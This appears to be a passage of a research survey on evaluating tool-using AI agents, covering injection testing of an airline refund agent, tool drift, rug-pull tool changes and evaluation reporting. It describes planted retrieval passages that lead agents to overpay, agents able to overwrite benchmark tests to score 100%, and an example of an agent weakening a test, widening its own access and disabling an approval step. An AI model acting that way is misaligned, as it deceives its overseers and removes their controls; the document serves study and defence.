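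METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asks testers in its evaluation guidelines (2024) to provide "the best available scaffolding + tooling". Scaffolding is the software around the model, and makes up much of what this field calls the harness. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses that it hadn't yet confirmed by experiment. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and lists access to external tools as one way to reach it.

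The EU's AI Code of Practice also supports this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use methods, such as tools, that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. These methods must also match what likely misusers could do.

The best-case score is the maximum over a set $T$ of tool setups, so testing only a few gives a lower bound. Incomplete testing therefore understates risk in both worst-case and best-case evaluations, because weak attacks make an agent look secure and weak tools make a model look incapable.

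$T$ needs limits too, because any model can pass a hacking test if one of its tools is a human expert who does the work. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes comparing the testers with the people the test is meant to represent. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and labour than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so if the contractors fail, that is evidence the terrorists would too. Their failure is weaker evidence for an openly released model, because they don't have more skill and labour than everyone who tinkers with it.

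Tests for hijacking need worst-case and best-case assumptions at once. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A broken tool can also hide a successful injection. If `refund` times out just as a hijacked agent tries to pay a fraudster, the test records a failed attack. The cautious setup for the airline therefore combines a hostile `search_policy` with a `refund` that works perfectly.

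### Ordinary risk

Critics of worst-case testing can fairly object that it overstates the danger in ordinary use, where most customers have routine requests, such as changing a flight, and most policy passages contain only policy text. Dziemian and colleagues state that their results do not represent "real-world attack frequencies".

The minimum also leaves out how much a defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. Ma and colleagues report that adding DRIFT, which restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. An airline that looked only at attacks might accept that loss for very little protection.

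The airline can use the mean to estimate how many refund conversations will probably go wrong next month if conditions stay as they are, but it needs the minimum to estimate what will happen once someone finds the weak point and uses it repeatedly. A rare attack can become common in a day, because a single planted passage reaches every customer whose question retrieves it.

A low minimum doesn't have to rule out deployment, since the airline can limit what a successful attack costs. If `refund` itself rejects any payment above the fare difference on a booking, no passage can make the agent pay out more than $60 on K7Q2XD. That limit also covers attacks nobody has tried, as long as the check in `refund` works and the attacker can't alter the fares.

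## Tools that are learned or updated between evaluations

A payment limit inside `refund` protects the airline only as long as nobody changes `refund`. Suppose the airline tested one agent in March and tests a newer one in September. By September, the airline has edited its policy documents, the payment service may have changed its replies, and the supplier may have retrained the retriever. The March score was measured with the March tools, so it applies to September's customers only if the tools have stayed the same in every way that matters, and few evaluators check whether they have.

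Changes to tools fall into five groups:

| Change | Example at the airline | Does a version number reveal it? | Earlier assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | `refund` renames the parameter for the amount | Usually, if the supplier versions its interface | Old calls still fit, including those in a recording |
| Behaviour drift | `refund` starts to return "success" once it has queued a payment | Often not | `refund` returns success only after the money has moved |
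| Changed content | The airline withdraws a refund rule | No, because the search software is the same | The goal records still describe the right outcome |
| Retrained component | The supplier retrains the retriever behind `search_policy` | Only if each trained model has its own name | The measured share of correct search results still holds |
| Tool written by the agent | The agent saves a script that works out fare differences | No, unless the harness stores every edit | Every run starts with the same tools |

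### Interface drift

Interface drift is a change in a tool's name, parameters, format or documentation. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how much it hurts agents' performance when the tool still does the same job. The three kinds of edit they tested were adding outdated examples to a tool's description, renaming or reordering its parameters, and placing "distractor" tools with similar descriptions next to it. An agent that used the new parameter names got full credit.

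To check that such edits are realistic, they reviewed 11 changelog entries from the payment company Stripe and the workspace software Notion. Stripe had renamed a parameter for settlement timing, added default values to custom fields on payment links, and replaced its methods for previewing invoices. Six entries matched the first two kinds of edit, three resembled the distractors, and two were restructurings too large for the experiment.

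The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, which hides the details of a tool call in a group conversation, it scored as follows:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Changed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The first two drops are within noise, since the score before any edit also varied by a point between runs. The distractor caused most of the decline. An agent can therefore do worse on a task even when the tool it needs hasn't changed. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark with more than 552 tools from 65 services, warns that the number of tools may fluctuate because providers can add and withdraw them. The benchmark's difficulty could change as a result.

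On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, harsher interface edits with three distractors broke 45 calls that Qwen3.5-9B had got right. GPT-4o-mini was much less sensitive, falling from 86.5% to 84.0%. An interface update between two evaluations can therefore change the gap between two models, or even their order.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also added a repair step to the harness. It checks each call against the current parameter list, shows the model any errors and lets it try again. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 58.0% to 80.5% on the harsher test, while a plain second attempt reached only 61.0% in a separate run. All 45 broken calls were invalid in form, so a program could detect them without access to the right answer. But 12 of the 45 improvements were on tasks the model had failed even before the drift. If an evaluator introduced the repair step along with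 a tool update, the new score would combine recovery from the drift with a general improvement in the harness.

### Behaviour drift behind a fixed version

Behaviour drift is a change in what a tool returns or does while its interface stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured it on 59 read-only tools from 16 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They recorded each tool's replies to a set of calls, then sent exactly the same calls 11 times over 11 weeks. The servers' recorded versions never changed, but seven tools did:

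- Three weather tools returned new weather, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted away from its original answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, it had moved 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. Two other tools on the same server stayed at 0.
- Three tools changed when the researchers reinstalled them at the same version. The researchers had pinned the version of each server, but the development kit behind these servers accepts a range of versions of a validation library, so a reinstall can bring in a different one. Only the wording of error messages changed.

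Another tool's output changed because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer. The researchers left this case out of their count, but assumptions about a tool have to cover the machine it runs on as well as the software.

The count of seven probably misses some drift in search tools. The researchers counted a tool as changed only if its later output differed from the recording by more than repeated calls had differed from each other at the start. One documentation search tool's rankings varied so much between calls that no later change could have exceeded this baseline. Repeating a query is therefore a poor way to find drift in the tools that change most. A better test would check whether the right document still appears near the top.

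Whether a search index gives stale answers depends on how often its records change, as well as on the index's age. *ChurnBench* (2026) tested an index that refreshed different records on different schedules. Stale answers appeared only where records changed about as fast as the index refreshed them. At the airline, a storm waiver that changes daily would often be wrong in an index that updates weekly, while the rule on cabin bags could stay correct for a year.

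Changed content can also invalidate the answer key. If the airline withdraws the rule that allows refunds of fare differences, an agent that reads the new policy will correctly refuse the $60 refund, but a grader that still uses March's goal records will fail the agent.

### Models behind a stable name

Retrained components are often language models that another company hosts, such as a sub-agent, a grader or a simulated customer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a model can change while keeping the same name. The provider may keep the model but alter its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, or it may replace the model, and neither change is visible in the response.

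*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises measurements of how models change over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. They also queried the same version twice and found that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, a baseline for ordinary variation. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

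Using a dated model name reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers in June and August using the same pinned checkpoint, meaning a fixed set of model weights. One measure of bias had halved while a closely related one was unchanged, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. The paper concludes that pinning a model's weights doesn't pin its behavior, because customers cannot fix the software that serves the model. An evaluator can avoid most of this by keeping the grader's weights on a local machine, though this usually means using a less capable grader.

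### Repairs that pass the usual test

When an update breaks a tool, someone has to repair the code that uses it, and the repair can introduce silent errors. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs by language models after upgrades of the programming environments Python and Node.js and the database program SQLite. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes. Some changes, such as the removal of a function, cause an error message. Others leave every call working but change the result. For example, Python's `sum()` became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those stored in a ledger.

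In the main experiment, a repair was a combination of code fragments from a fixed menu. This allowed the researchers to run every possible repair and test it against hidden requirements. They then asked how many of the wrong repairs a release check would let through:

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs plus one based on the release note | 6.5% |
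| Typical inputs plus up to three by a model that read the release note | 7.0% |

The extra input in the second row had an advantage because the researchers wrote it and required it to expose the fault in the unrepaired program. GPT-5.6-luna, the model in the third row, did almost as well without access to the program or the hidden tests. In a later stage, the researchers tried inputs from two smaller models, and neither model met the study's threshold.

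The benefit shrank when a capable model wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, using the input from the release note reduced the share that the check released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made far fewer mistakes, but they were harder to catch.

The same reasoning applies to `refund`, although the study's claims do not cover web services. Suppose the payment company announces a new rounding rule. A test refund of exactly $60 will pass before and after the update, but one that involves a currency conversion might not. The airline can use the release note to choose which refund to test.

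Existing drift benchmarks mostly test other things. In their review, Chen and colleagues describe ToolDriftBench, which tests interface drift by adding, renaming and withdrawing tools and measuring how far task success falls. Bench2Robust's failures include drift and episodes in which no workable route remains and the agent should stop. DynamicMCPBench scores agents' effects on live servers.

### Tools that agents write

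Some agents write their own tools and keep them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023 that saves each routine it has verified as a program and combines these programs in later tasks. Its toolset changes during the evaluation by design, so the stability assumption fails. Two agents that start with identical tools soon have different ones, and the order of the tasks affects which tools are available for a hard task.

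*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested such tools separately from the answers they helped produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through sessions of 11 tasks in a fixed order. Some tasks required a new tool, and later tasks offered a chance to reuse it or checked whether earlier functions still worked. The researchers kept the source code of 222 tools and ran each on five or six new inputs for its intended job. Of these tools, 215 ran without errors but gave wrong results for every input.

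The researchers' comparison programs passed all the tests, so the tests were passable. Still, 97% of the agents' tools scored zero, which is so extreme that strict output formats may have contributed. The agents also solved only about a third of their tasks. The pilot used one small model, so it provides little evidence about the tools stronger agents would leave behind. It does show why a task score isn't enough to judge the tools, since a script that correctly calculates the fare difference on K7Q2XD as $60 could return 60 every time.

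When an agent saves tools between tasks, an evaluator can delete them after each task so that every task has the same starting point. This also removes the agent's ability to learn, which may be what the test should measure. The evaluator can instead treat the saved tools as part of the agent, fix the order of the tasks, and store a copy of every tool after each task.

### The comparison problem

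Suppose the airline's March agent solved 60% of the tasks and the September agent solves 61%. The airline has changed both the model and the tools, so the one-point gain doesn't show how much better the new model is. If the airline can still run the old versions, it can test all four combinations:

| | Old tools | New tools | Effect of new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| New model | 66 | 61 | −5 |
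| **Effect of new model** | +6 | +9 | |

The new model is much better, by 6 points on the old tools and 9 on the new ones. The new tools made the tasks harder and hid most of that improvement. The same gain of 1 point therefore has two equally valid breakdowns:

$$(66 - 60) + (61 - 66) = 6 - 5 = 1$$

$$(52 - 60) + (61 - 52) = -8 + 9 = 1$$

They differ because the effect of the model depends on the tools. This dependence is called the interaction, and its size is

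$$61 - 66 - 52 + 60 = 3.$$

The new model loses 3 points less from the tool update than the old one. The relevant figure is 9 for an airline choosing a model to run on its new tools, and 6 for someone extending a series of scores from the original benchmark.

The interaction is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because it combines the errors of four scores. If each score comes from 1,000 separate conversations, the standard error is about 1.5 points for each score, 2.2 for each model effect and 3.1 for the interaction. The model effects of 6 and 9 points would be clear, but an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Running all four combinations on the same tasks usually reduces the error.

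*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, gives similar advice for when the model and the prompt change together. It recommends isolating each change before testing the combination.

### A real two-by-two

*OpenTools*, a shared collection of tools for agents, provides data for such a table. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, compared it with an older toolbox called OctoTools while keeping the agent design the same. These are their average scores over five groups of tasks for agents with the ReAct design:

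| | OctoTools | OpenTools | Effect of toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3 | 58.2 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.2 | 78.1 | +3.9 |
| **Effect of model** | +24.9 | +19.9 | |

The effects are differences between the rounded scores. The better toolbox helped the weaker model more, so the measured gap between the models shrank by about 5 points. An evaluator who upgraded the model and the toolbox together would report a gain of 28.8 points.

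Dang and colleagues attribute the toolbox effect to more accurate tools, but OpenTools also has more tools than OctoTools (42 versus 13), including specialised maze solvers. The researchers chose the tools for each task differently in the two conditions as well. The comparison therefore shows that the toolbox matters, but it does not isolate the effect of individual tools' reliability.

One framework separates tool-use accuracy, which is whether the agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly, from intrinsic tool accuracy, which is whether the tool then returns the right result. Maintainers measure intrinsic accuracy by running each tool on its own tests without an agent, and they store the outcome with the tool's version. When a user reports a failure and a maintainer accepts it, the case becomes a permanent test, so a later update that brings the bug back will fail that test.

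Testing `search_policy` separately can help the airline explain the drop from 60 to 52. If the tool finds the right passage for 94% of test queries in March and 83% in September, the retriever is a likely cause. The test suite has to be the same on both dates, because a suite that grows with every reported failure gets harder over time and could make an unchanged tool appear to get worse.

### When the old tool is gone

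The airline can't measure the 66 in its table if the payment company has switched off the old service, because that score requires running the new model with the old tools. A recording of the old tools helps only where the new model makes the same calls. If the old model is still available, the airline can measure its score with the new tools, 52, and learn that the model effect with those tools is 9 points.

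If the provider has retired the old model as well, only the 60 and the 61 remain. Let $m$ be the model's contribution to the gain and $t$ that of the tools. All the airline knows is that

$$m + t = 1.$$

A better model with worse tools ($m = 6$, $t = -5$) and a worse model with better tools ($m = -4$, $t = 5$) both fit this equation. Running more September conversations wouldn't show which is correct.

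A reference agent, meaning a fixed agent that the evaluator runs at every evaluation, can recover part of the answer. Ideally, its weights are on the evaluator's own machine so that no provider can alter it. Suppose it scored 50 in March and 43 in September. The agent didn't change, so the new tools lowered its score by 7 points. If they would have lowered the old model's score by the same amount, the new model's advantage on the new tools is about $1 - (-7) = 8$ points, close to the true 9.

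Using an old agent to measure the effect of a tool update assumes that the effect is the same for every agent. A weak agent that never gets as far as issuing a refund won't score lower when `refund` gets worse, so its score would make the tools look unchanged. Running two or three reference agents of different strength gives some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of agent.

Anchor tasks are a small set of tasks that every new agent attempts with tools the evaluator never changes, such as a replica of the booking system that the airline hosts itself. If the March agent solved 70% of them and the September agent solves 75%, the difference can't come from changes in the tools. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions to compare one year's candidates with the next. Anchor tasks don't measure how well the new agent uses the new tools, and they lose their value if developers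 train on them.

Both methods need a score from before the update. An evaluator who thinks of them in September can no longer run the reference agent on the March tools.

A retrained grader is easier to handle because it acts only after the conversation has ended. If the airline kept its March transcripts and final records, the September grader can score both sets of conversations. A retrained simulated customer requires new runs, because it would have written different messages and the agent would have answered differently.

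### Tools altered after approval

In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until users approve it, and then its maker or an attacker changes what it does. The change breaks the evaluator's stability assumption and is deliberately timed to follow approval. More testing before approval doesn't help, because the tool is harmless at that point. The evaluation results remain correct for the earlier version of the tool, which the agent no longer uses.

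Chen and colleagues, who ran the 11-week census, also simulated this by replacing the tools in 16 benchmark tasks with altered versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. They repeated each of the agent's calls on the original tools to find the wrong values. Of the 1,476 calls they could check this way, 93 had returned something the original tool would not have, and these affected 15 of the 16 tasks.

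The agent nevertheless had a 100% task success rate on the benchmark with both the original and the altered tools. Ratings of how fully it had completed each task didn't fall either, though these came from the same model as the agent, which may have made them lenient. A team that watched only the success rate would have seen no sign of a problem.

Their defence, ProbeID, compares a tool with its own past behaviour:

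1. At approval, a program generates up to 512 valid calls and stores the tool's replies.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID sends it some or all of these calls again.
3. It ignores fields that always change, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new replies differ from the stored ones.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it blocks the tool.

With this check, the number of affected tasks fell from 15 to 9. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose stored calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool worked on tables that the agent had created earlier, but its stored calls referred to tables that didn't exist, so both versions correctly reported finding nothing. The airline would have the same problem if it tested `read_reservation` only with invented booking codes.

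The full check took 126,428 test calls to protect 1,323 calls by the agent. A stricter comparison with at most 32 stored calls per check took 8,412 test calls and did about as well, though the researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results. Comparing replies cannot detect a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying customer data to someone else. The airline also cannot test the live `refund` tool this way, because every test call would pay out money.

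### When an update should void a result

Under a contract, an evaluation result still applies if the updated tool meets the assumption the evaluator made about the tool. In practice, nobody can verify this completely, so evaluators need a rule for when to test again.

Evaluators also have to find out when a tool has changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Rechecking only the 5% of entries that had changed most in the past would find only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash (a short fingerprint of the text) changes, and periodically going through the whole registry.

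A hash can detect changes to registry text, which is only a short description of each server. A server's behaviour can change while the hash stays the same, so the airline would also need to repeat a set of test calls on a schedule.

The strictest rule is that every update voids the result. It leaves no room for wishful judgement about which changes are harmless, and it covers behaviour that no test reaches. It is also expensive. In the census, 7 of 59 tools changed within 11 weeks. If the airline's four tools changed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one change in that time would be

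$$1 - \left(\tfrac{52}{59}\right)^4 \approx 40\%.$$

Many of those changes would be trivial, such as a reworded error message. The rule also fails when nobody announces an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models change weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the address that customers call. Anyone who adopts this rule for a hosted tool should therefore also give the result an expiry date.

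Under a more lenient rule, the result stands until a contract test fails. The airline would repeat its checks of the `refund` postcondition after each update and keep the March result if they all pass. This takes little work, and harmless changes don't invalidate the result. But passing shows only that the tested calls still work. Sixty randomly chosen calls have a 95% chance of catching a change that affects one reply in 20, but only a 6% chance if it affects one in 1,000. The study of runtime upgrades suggests adding calls based on the release note, which helps only if a release note mentions the change.

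Contract tests are weakest for learned tools. A programmer who changes one rule in `refund` can usually say which calls the change affects, whereas retraining a retriever can change its ranking for any query. The possible queries are unlimited, and most have no agreed right answer to test against. Requiring the new rankings to match the old ones exactly doesn't work either, since almost every update will change some rankings, often for the better.

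For such tools it makes more sense to void the result only when the change exceeds a stated tolerance. The airline could decide in advance that its result stands as long as `search_policy` finds the right passage for at least 92% of test queries, compared with 94% in March. This allows for ordinary variation and focuses on what customers would notice. It has three weaknesses:

- **Averages hide local damage.** A retriever could improve on baggage questions, get much worse on refunds and keep the same average. The airline should set a separate limit for refund queries.
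- **Small changes add up.** Between days 22 and 48, the Amazon documentation tool never moved more than 0.06 from one check to the next, but by then it was 0.67 away from its original answers. The comparison must always be with the version in the original evaluation.
- **Narrow tolerances need large samples.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 92%, the airline would need about 2,500 queries for each version, or fewer if it uses the same queries for both.

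A tolerance on average quality also doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one query that returns a hostile passage. After retraining the retriever, the airline should repeat its injection tests even if average quality hasn't changed.

The best rule therefore depends on the tool. Any known update to `refund` should void the results that rely on it, because the tool rarely changes and a single new behaviour can cost money. `search_policy` changes every time someone edits a document, so the only workable rule is to accept changes up to a set tolerance. In both cases the airline can limit how much of the evaluation it has to repeat. For example, if `refund` itself enforces the limit, the March finding that the agent never refunds more than the fare difference still holds when only the retriever has changed.

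## What an evaluation report should say about its tools

To judge in September whether its March result still applies, the airline needs a record of the tools as they were in March. The record should give the version of `refund`, whether it was a replica or the live service, and what "success" meant. Several guides and record formats cover parts of this.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The most specific guidance is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 and applied to ten well-known benchmarks. Six of its items concern tools and the environment:

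| Item | What the benchmark's developer has to do | Benchmarks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| T.1 | Give the versions of tools and packages in the prompt | MLE-bench, GAIA, KernelBench |
| T.2 | Keep outside services available and manage their rate limits | WebArena, GAIA |
| T.3 | Detect interruptions and stop the evaluation | WebArena, GAIA |
| T.4 | Clear old data and state before each task | BIRD |
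| T.5 | Isolate the agent from the answers | SWE-Lancer, KernelBench |
| T.6 | Freeze the environment at release | OSWorld |

Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench passed all six items, and the ten benchmarks together passed 49 of 60 checks. That total is inflated, because 16 of the passes are for T.2 and T.3 at benchmarks that, according to Zhu and colleagues, need no outside services. WebArena and GAIA, the two that do need them, failed both items, so the results include no example of a benchmark that handles an outage well.

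Small details of the setup caused some of the failures. BIRD, which tests whether agents can write database queries, neither resets its database between runs nor protects it from changes, so one run can alter the data for the next. SWE-Lancer, a set of software engineering jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. An agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing the work.

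Some of the passes were given leniently. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench passed T.5, but CAISI found that agents had read a bug fix online or found an answer in a configuration file. GAIA passed T.6 as a static environment, although its agents search the web, which changes. OSWorld passed T.2 because it uses no outside APIs, but its Chrome tasks run on live websites. Changes to those sites lowered one agent's score on these tasks by 28 points.

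A trial run can reveal flaws that are hard to spot on paper. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, they noticed that agents kept passing one type of attack. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it could contact the server directly over a shared network. Closing that route cut agents' success rates by 10%.

A benchmark can pass all six items and still have a `refund` tool that falsely reports success. The items don't cover whether tool results are true, whether anyone is trying to mislead the agent, or how well a learned tool such as a retriever works. T.6 also rules out live testing. An evaluator who wants to include the real payment service's delays can't freeze the service, and should explain the choice to test it live.

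The checklist has a separate part on reporting, in which Zhu and colleagues ask developers to estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove. Their worked example uses BIRD, where a check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the answer keys were wrong. With an error rate $e$ and a measured success rate $p_0$, they estimate the true rate as

$$e + (1 - 2e)\,p_0.$$

This lowers the top system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, and with sampling error its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13. But the formula holds only if a pass is as likely to be mistaken as a failure. If wrong answer keys only cause correct answers to be marked as failures, the true rate is $0.749/(1-0.1165)$, or about 85%. An error rate for a grader or a tool is therefore hard to use unless the evaluator also explains whether the errors raise or lower scores.

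### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, apply to both language models and agent systems, and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. CAISI, the part of NIST that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

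Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. Evaluators should document their protocol settings, look for bugs, share detailed results and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In Princeton's account, the passage closest to a tool assumption warns that conditions in the task environment can shift results in ways the statistics don't capture.

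The Princeton researchers who ran the fault tests on GAIA and τ-bench recommend adding fault injection, varied data formats and repeated runs of each task. These additions would show how an agent copes when its tools behave unexpectedly. Readers would still need to know how the tools behaved in the ordinary runs.

*Best Practice*, published in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft but excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions, such as how to configure the sandbox. For those, it refers readers to the NIST draft, a METR protocol, the Princeton reliability study and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some of its general advice still applies to tools. For example, evaluators who adjust a protocol between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If the airline lengthens the time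 limit on `refund` after watching the agent fail, the report should include that change.

The network also notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three depend on the tools:

- Internal validity means that the score reflects the ability under test and not a flaw in the setup. An answer key within the agent's reach would undermine it.
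- External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, so a replica of `refund` has to behave like the live service.
- Reproducibility means that another team can repeat the result, which is much easier with frozen tools.

The three requirements leave the choice of tools open, but an evaluator can hardly demonstrate any of them without describing the tools.

Gertler and colleagues found no law that prescribes a common record of an agent's harness. They note that the EU AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic event logs for high-risk systems. The documentation must cover testing procedures and planned changes.

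### Three record formats

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results and shows readers what information is missing from each. To count as reproducible, an agent result needs five entries: the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is), the maximum output length, the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. The system also flags large differences between scores that different parties report for the same model and benchmark, and lists the settings that differed. This helps readers spot a result with no named harness. But the same harness can run with a stub or a live service, so readers can't tell from its name which one `refund` was.

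*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that researchers publish the full record of every run behind a score. The record contains each tool call and its result, the state of the environment, the timing and any failures. It is accompanied by a "drops manifest", a list of what the score's calculation left out.

Such records let other people investigate questions that the original researchers didn't. Using the published records of GAP, a tool-safety study, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. They also re-graded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule could move a score by 20.9 points. On τ-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher depended on the grader.

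An auditor with the airline's records could check every "success" from `refund` against the state of the database at that moment. But a stub and a bank would return the same reply, so the auditor would still need to be told which one sent it.

Gertler and colleagues propose a record of the harness itself, divided into eight components that include the tool interfaces, the sandbox, the permissions, and the rules for retries and timeouts. They distinguish a release, which is the version a developer ships, from a run, which is one use of that version with particular settings. A complete record has five parts:

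1. What the release contains.
2. Which parts may change.
3. The configuration when a run begins.
4. Every material change during the run, with the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.
5. The configuration and outcome when the run ends.

The fourth part matters most for agents that can edit their own tools. In an example from the paper, an agent changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. Each change may look minor, but together they remove most of the controls. A description written on release day would show none of these changes.

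Gertler and colleagues exclude the environment from their definition of the harness. An entry for a `refund` tool would give its parameters, time limit and permissions, but not whether the payment service moves the money before it replies. In their sample entry, based on the documentation of the coding agent Claude Code, they also mark all three run-level records as something the product doesn't produce by itself, so evaluators would have to build that part.

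None of the three documents below covers all six dimensions of a tool assumption:

| Dimension | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Rollout Cards | Harness specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Not in the six items | A reader can compare replies with the recorded state | Outside its scope |
| Availability and timing | T.2 and T.3 | Failures and timing of each run | Retries and time limits |
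| State | T.4 | State during the run | The agent's memory, but not the environment |
| Reach | T.5, for answers only | Recorded changes to the environment | Sandbox and permissions |
| Adversity | Not in the six items | Keeps hostile text, but not what the attacker could do | Controls in force, but no description of the attacker |
| Stability over time | T.1 and T.6 | Fixed evidence of one set of runs | Versions, and changes during a run |

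### What published evaluations disclose

Two large audits found that even details easier to report than tool assumptions were mostly missing. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one entry needed to repeat the run. The agent results included neither the evaluation plan nor the limits.

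In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers filled in none of the basic entries, and the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% on average. These figures may be too low, because many results came from converted data files and leaderboards, and a setting that a paper mentions only in its text could count as missing.

Masters and colleagues inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None showed how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped next to the main score. They counted one repository twice because it handled failures in two ways, which made 51 entries. Of these, 31 dropped failed runs without a visible count, 11 included them in the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere.

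A report that omits the number of tool crashes can hide a broken tool. Suppose `refund` crashes in 5 of 50 conversations and the agent passes 36 of the other 45. The score is 72% if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures and 80% if the evaluator drops them. Without the number of crashes, a reader can't tell how they were scored, or that `refund` crashed at all.

### A statement for the airline

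Suppose the airline tested its refund agent in March on replicas of its booking and payment systems, with the real retriever. The agent completed 180 of 200 conversations correctly, or 90%. The report could describe each tool like this:

| Tool | Kind and version | Assumption | Evidence from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_reservation` | Working replica, version 3.2 | Returns the current booking | A program compared every reply with the database and found only the injected errors |
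| `change_reservation` | Working replica, version 3.2 | Returns success only after saving the change | The database's own log shows a saved change before each "success" |
| `refund` | Working replica, version 3.2, which rejects any amount above the fare difference | Returns success only after the money has moved | The test ledger shows a payment before each "success" |
| `search_policy` | Live retriever, model R-14, on a snapshot of the policy documents from 1 March | Finds the right passage for at least 92% of queries | It did so for 94% of 2,500 test queries |

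A second table covers what the tools have in common:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harness and other subsystems | Harness 1.8, at most 30 actions, no automatic retries. GPT-5.2 plays the customer. A program compares the final database with the goal. |
| State | Every conversation starts from the same copy of the database, and nobody else writes to it. The copy's hash matched at every start. |
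| Faults | A further 100 conversations had one `refund` timeout that moved no money, and 100 had one wrong fare from `read_reservation`. The agent completed 85 and 30 of them. Nobody tested an outage, or a payment that goes through before a timeout. |
| Adversary | An outsider can plant one passage in the policy documents and gets 25 attempts. In 100 new conversations with the best passage, the agent tried to overpay 12 times, and `refund` rejected all 12. Booking records count as trusted. |
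| Reach | The agent has only these four tools, and none holds a live payment key. A script tried to contact an outside server through each tool before and during the run, and the server logged no visit. |
| Learned parts | The retriever and the simulated customer. Another company hosts the customer's model and can change it without notice. |
| Excluded runs | None. Every conversation ran to the end. |
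| Comparison with live tools | In 50 conversations on the live systems with test bookings, `refund` replied "pending" in 2. The replica never gives this reply. |
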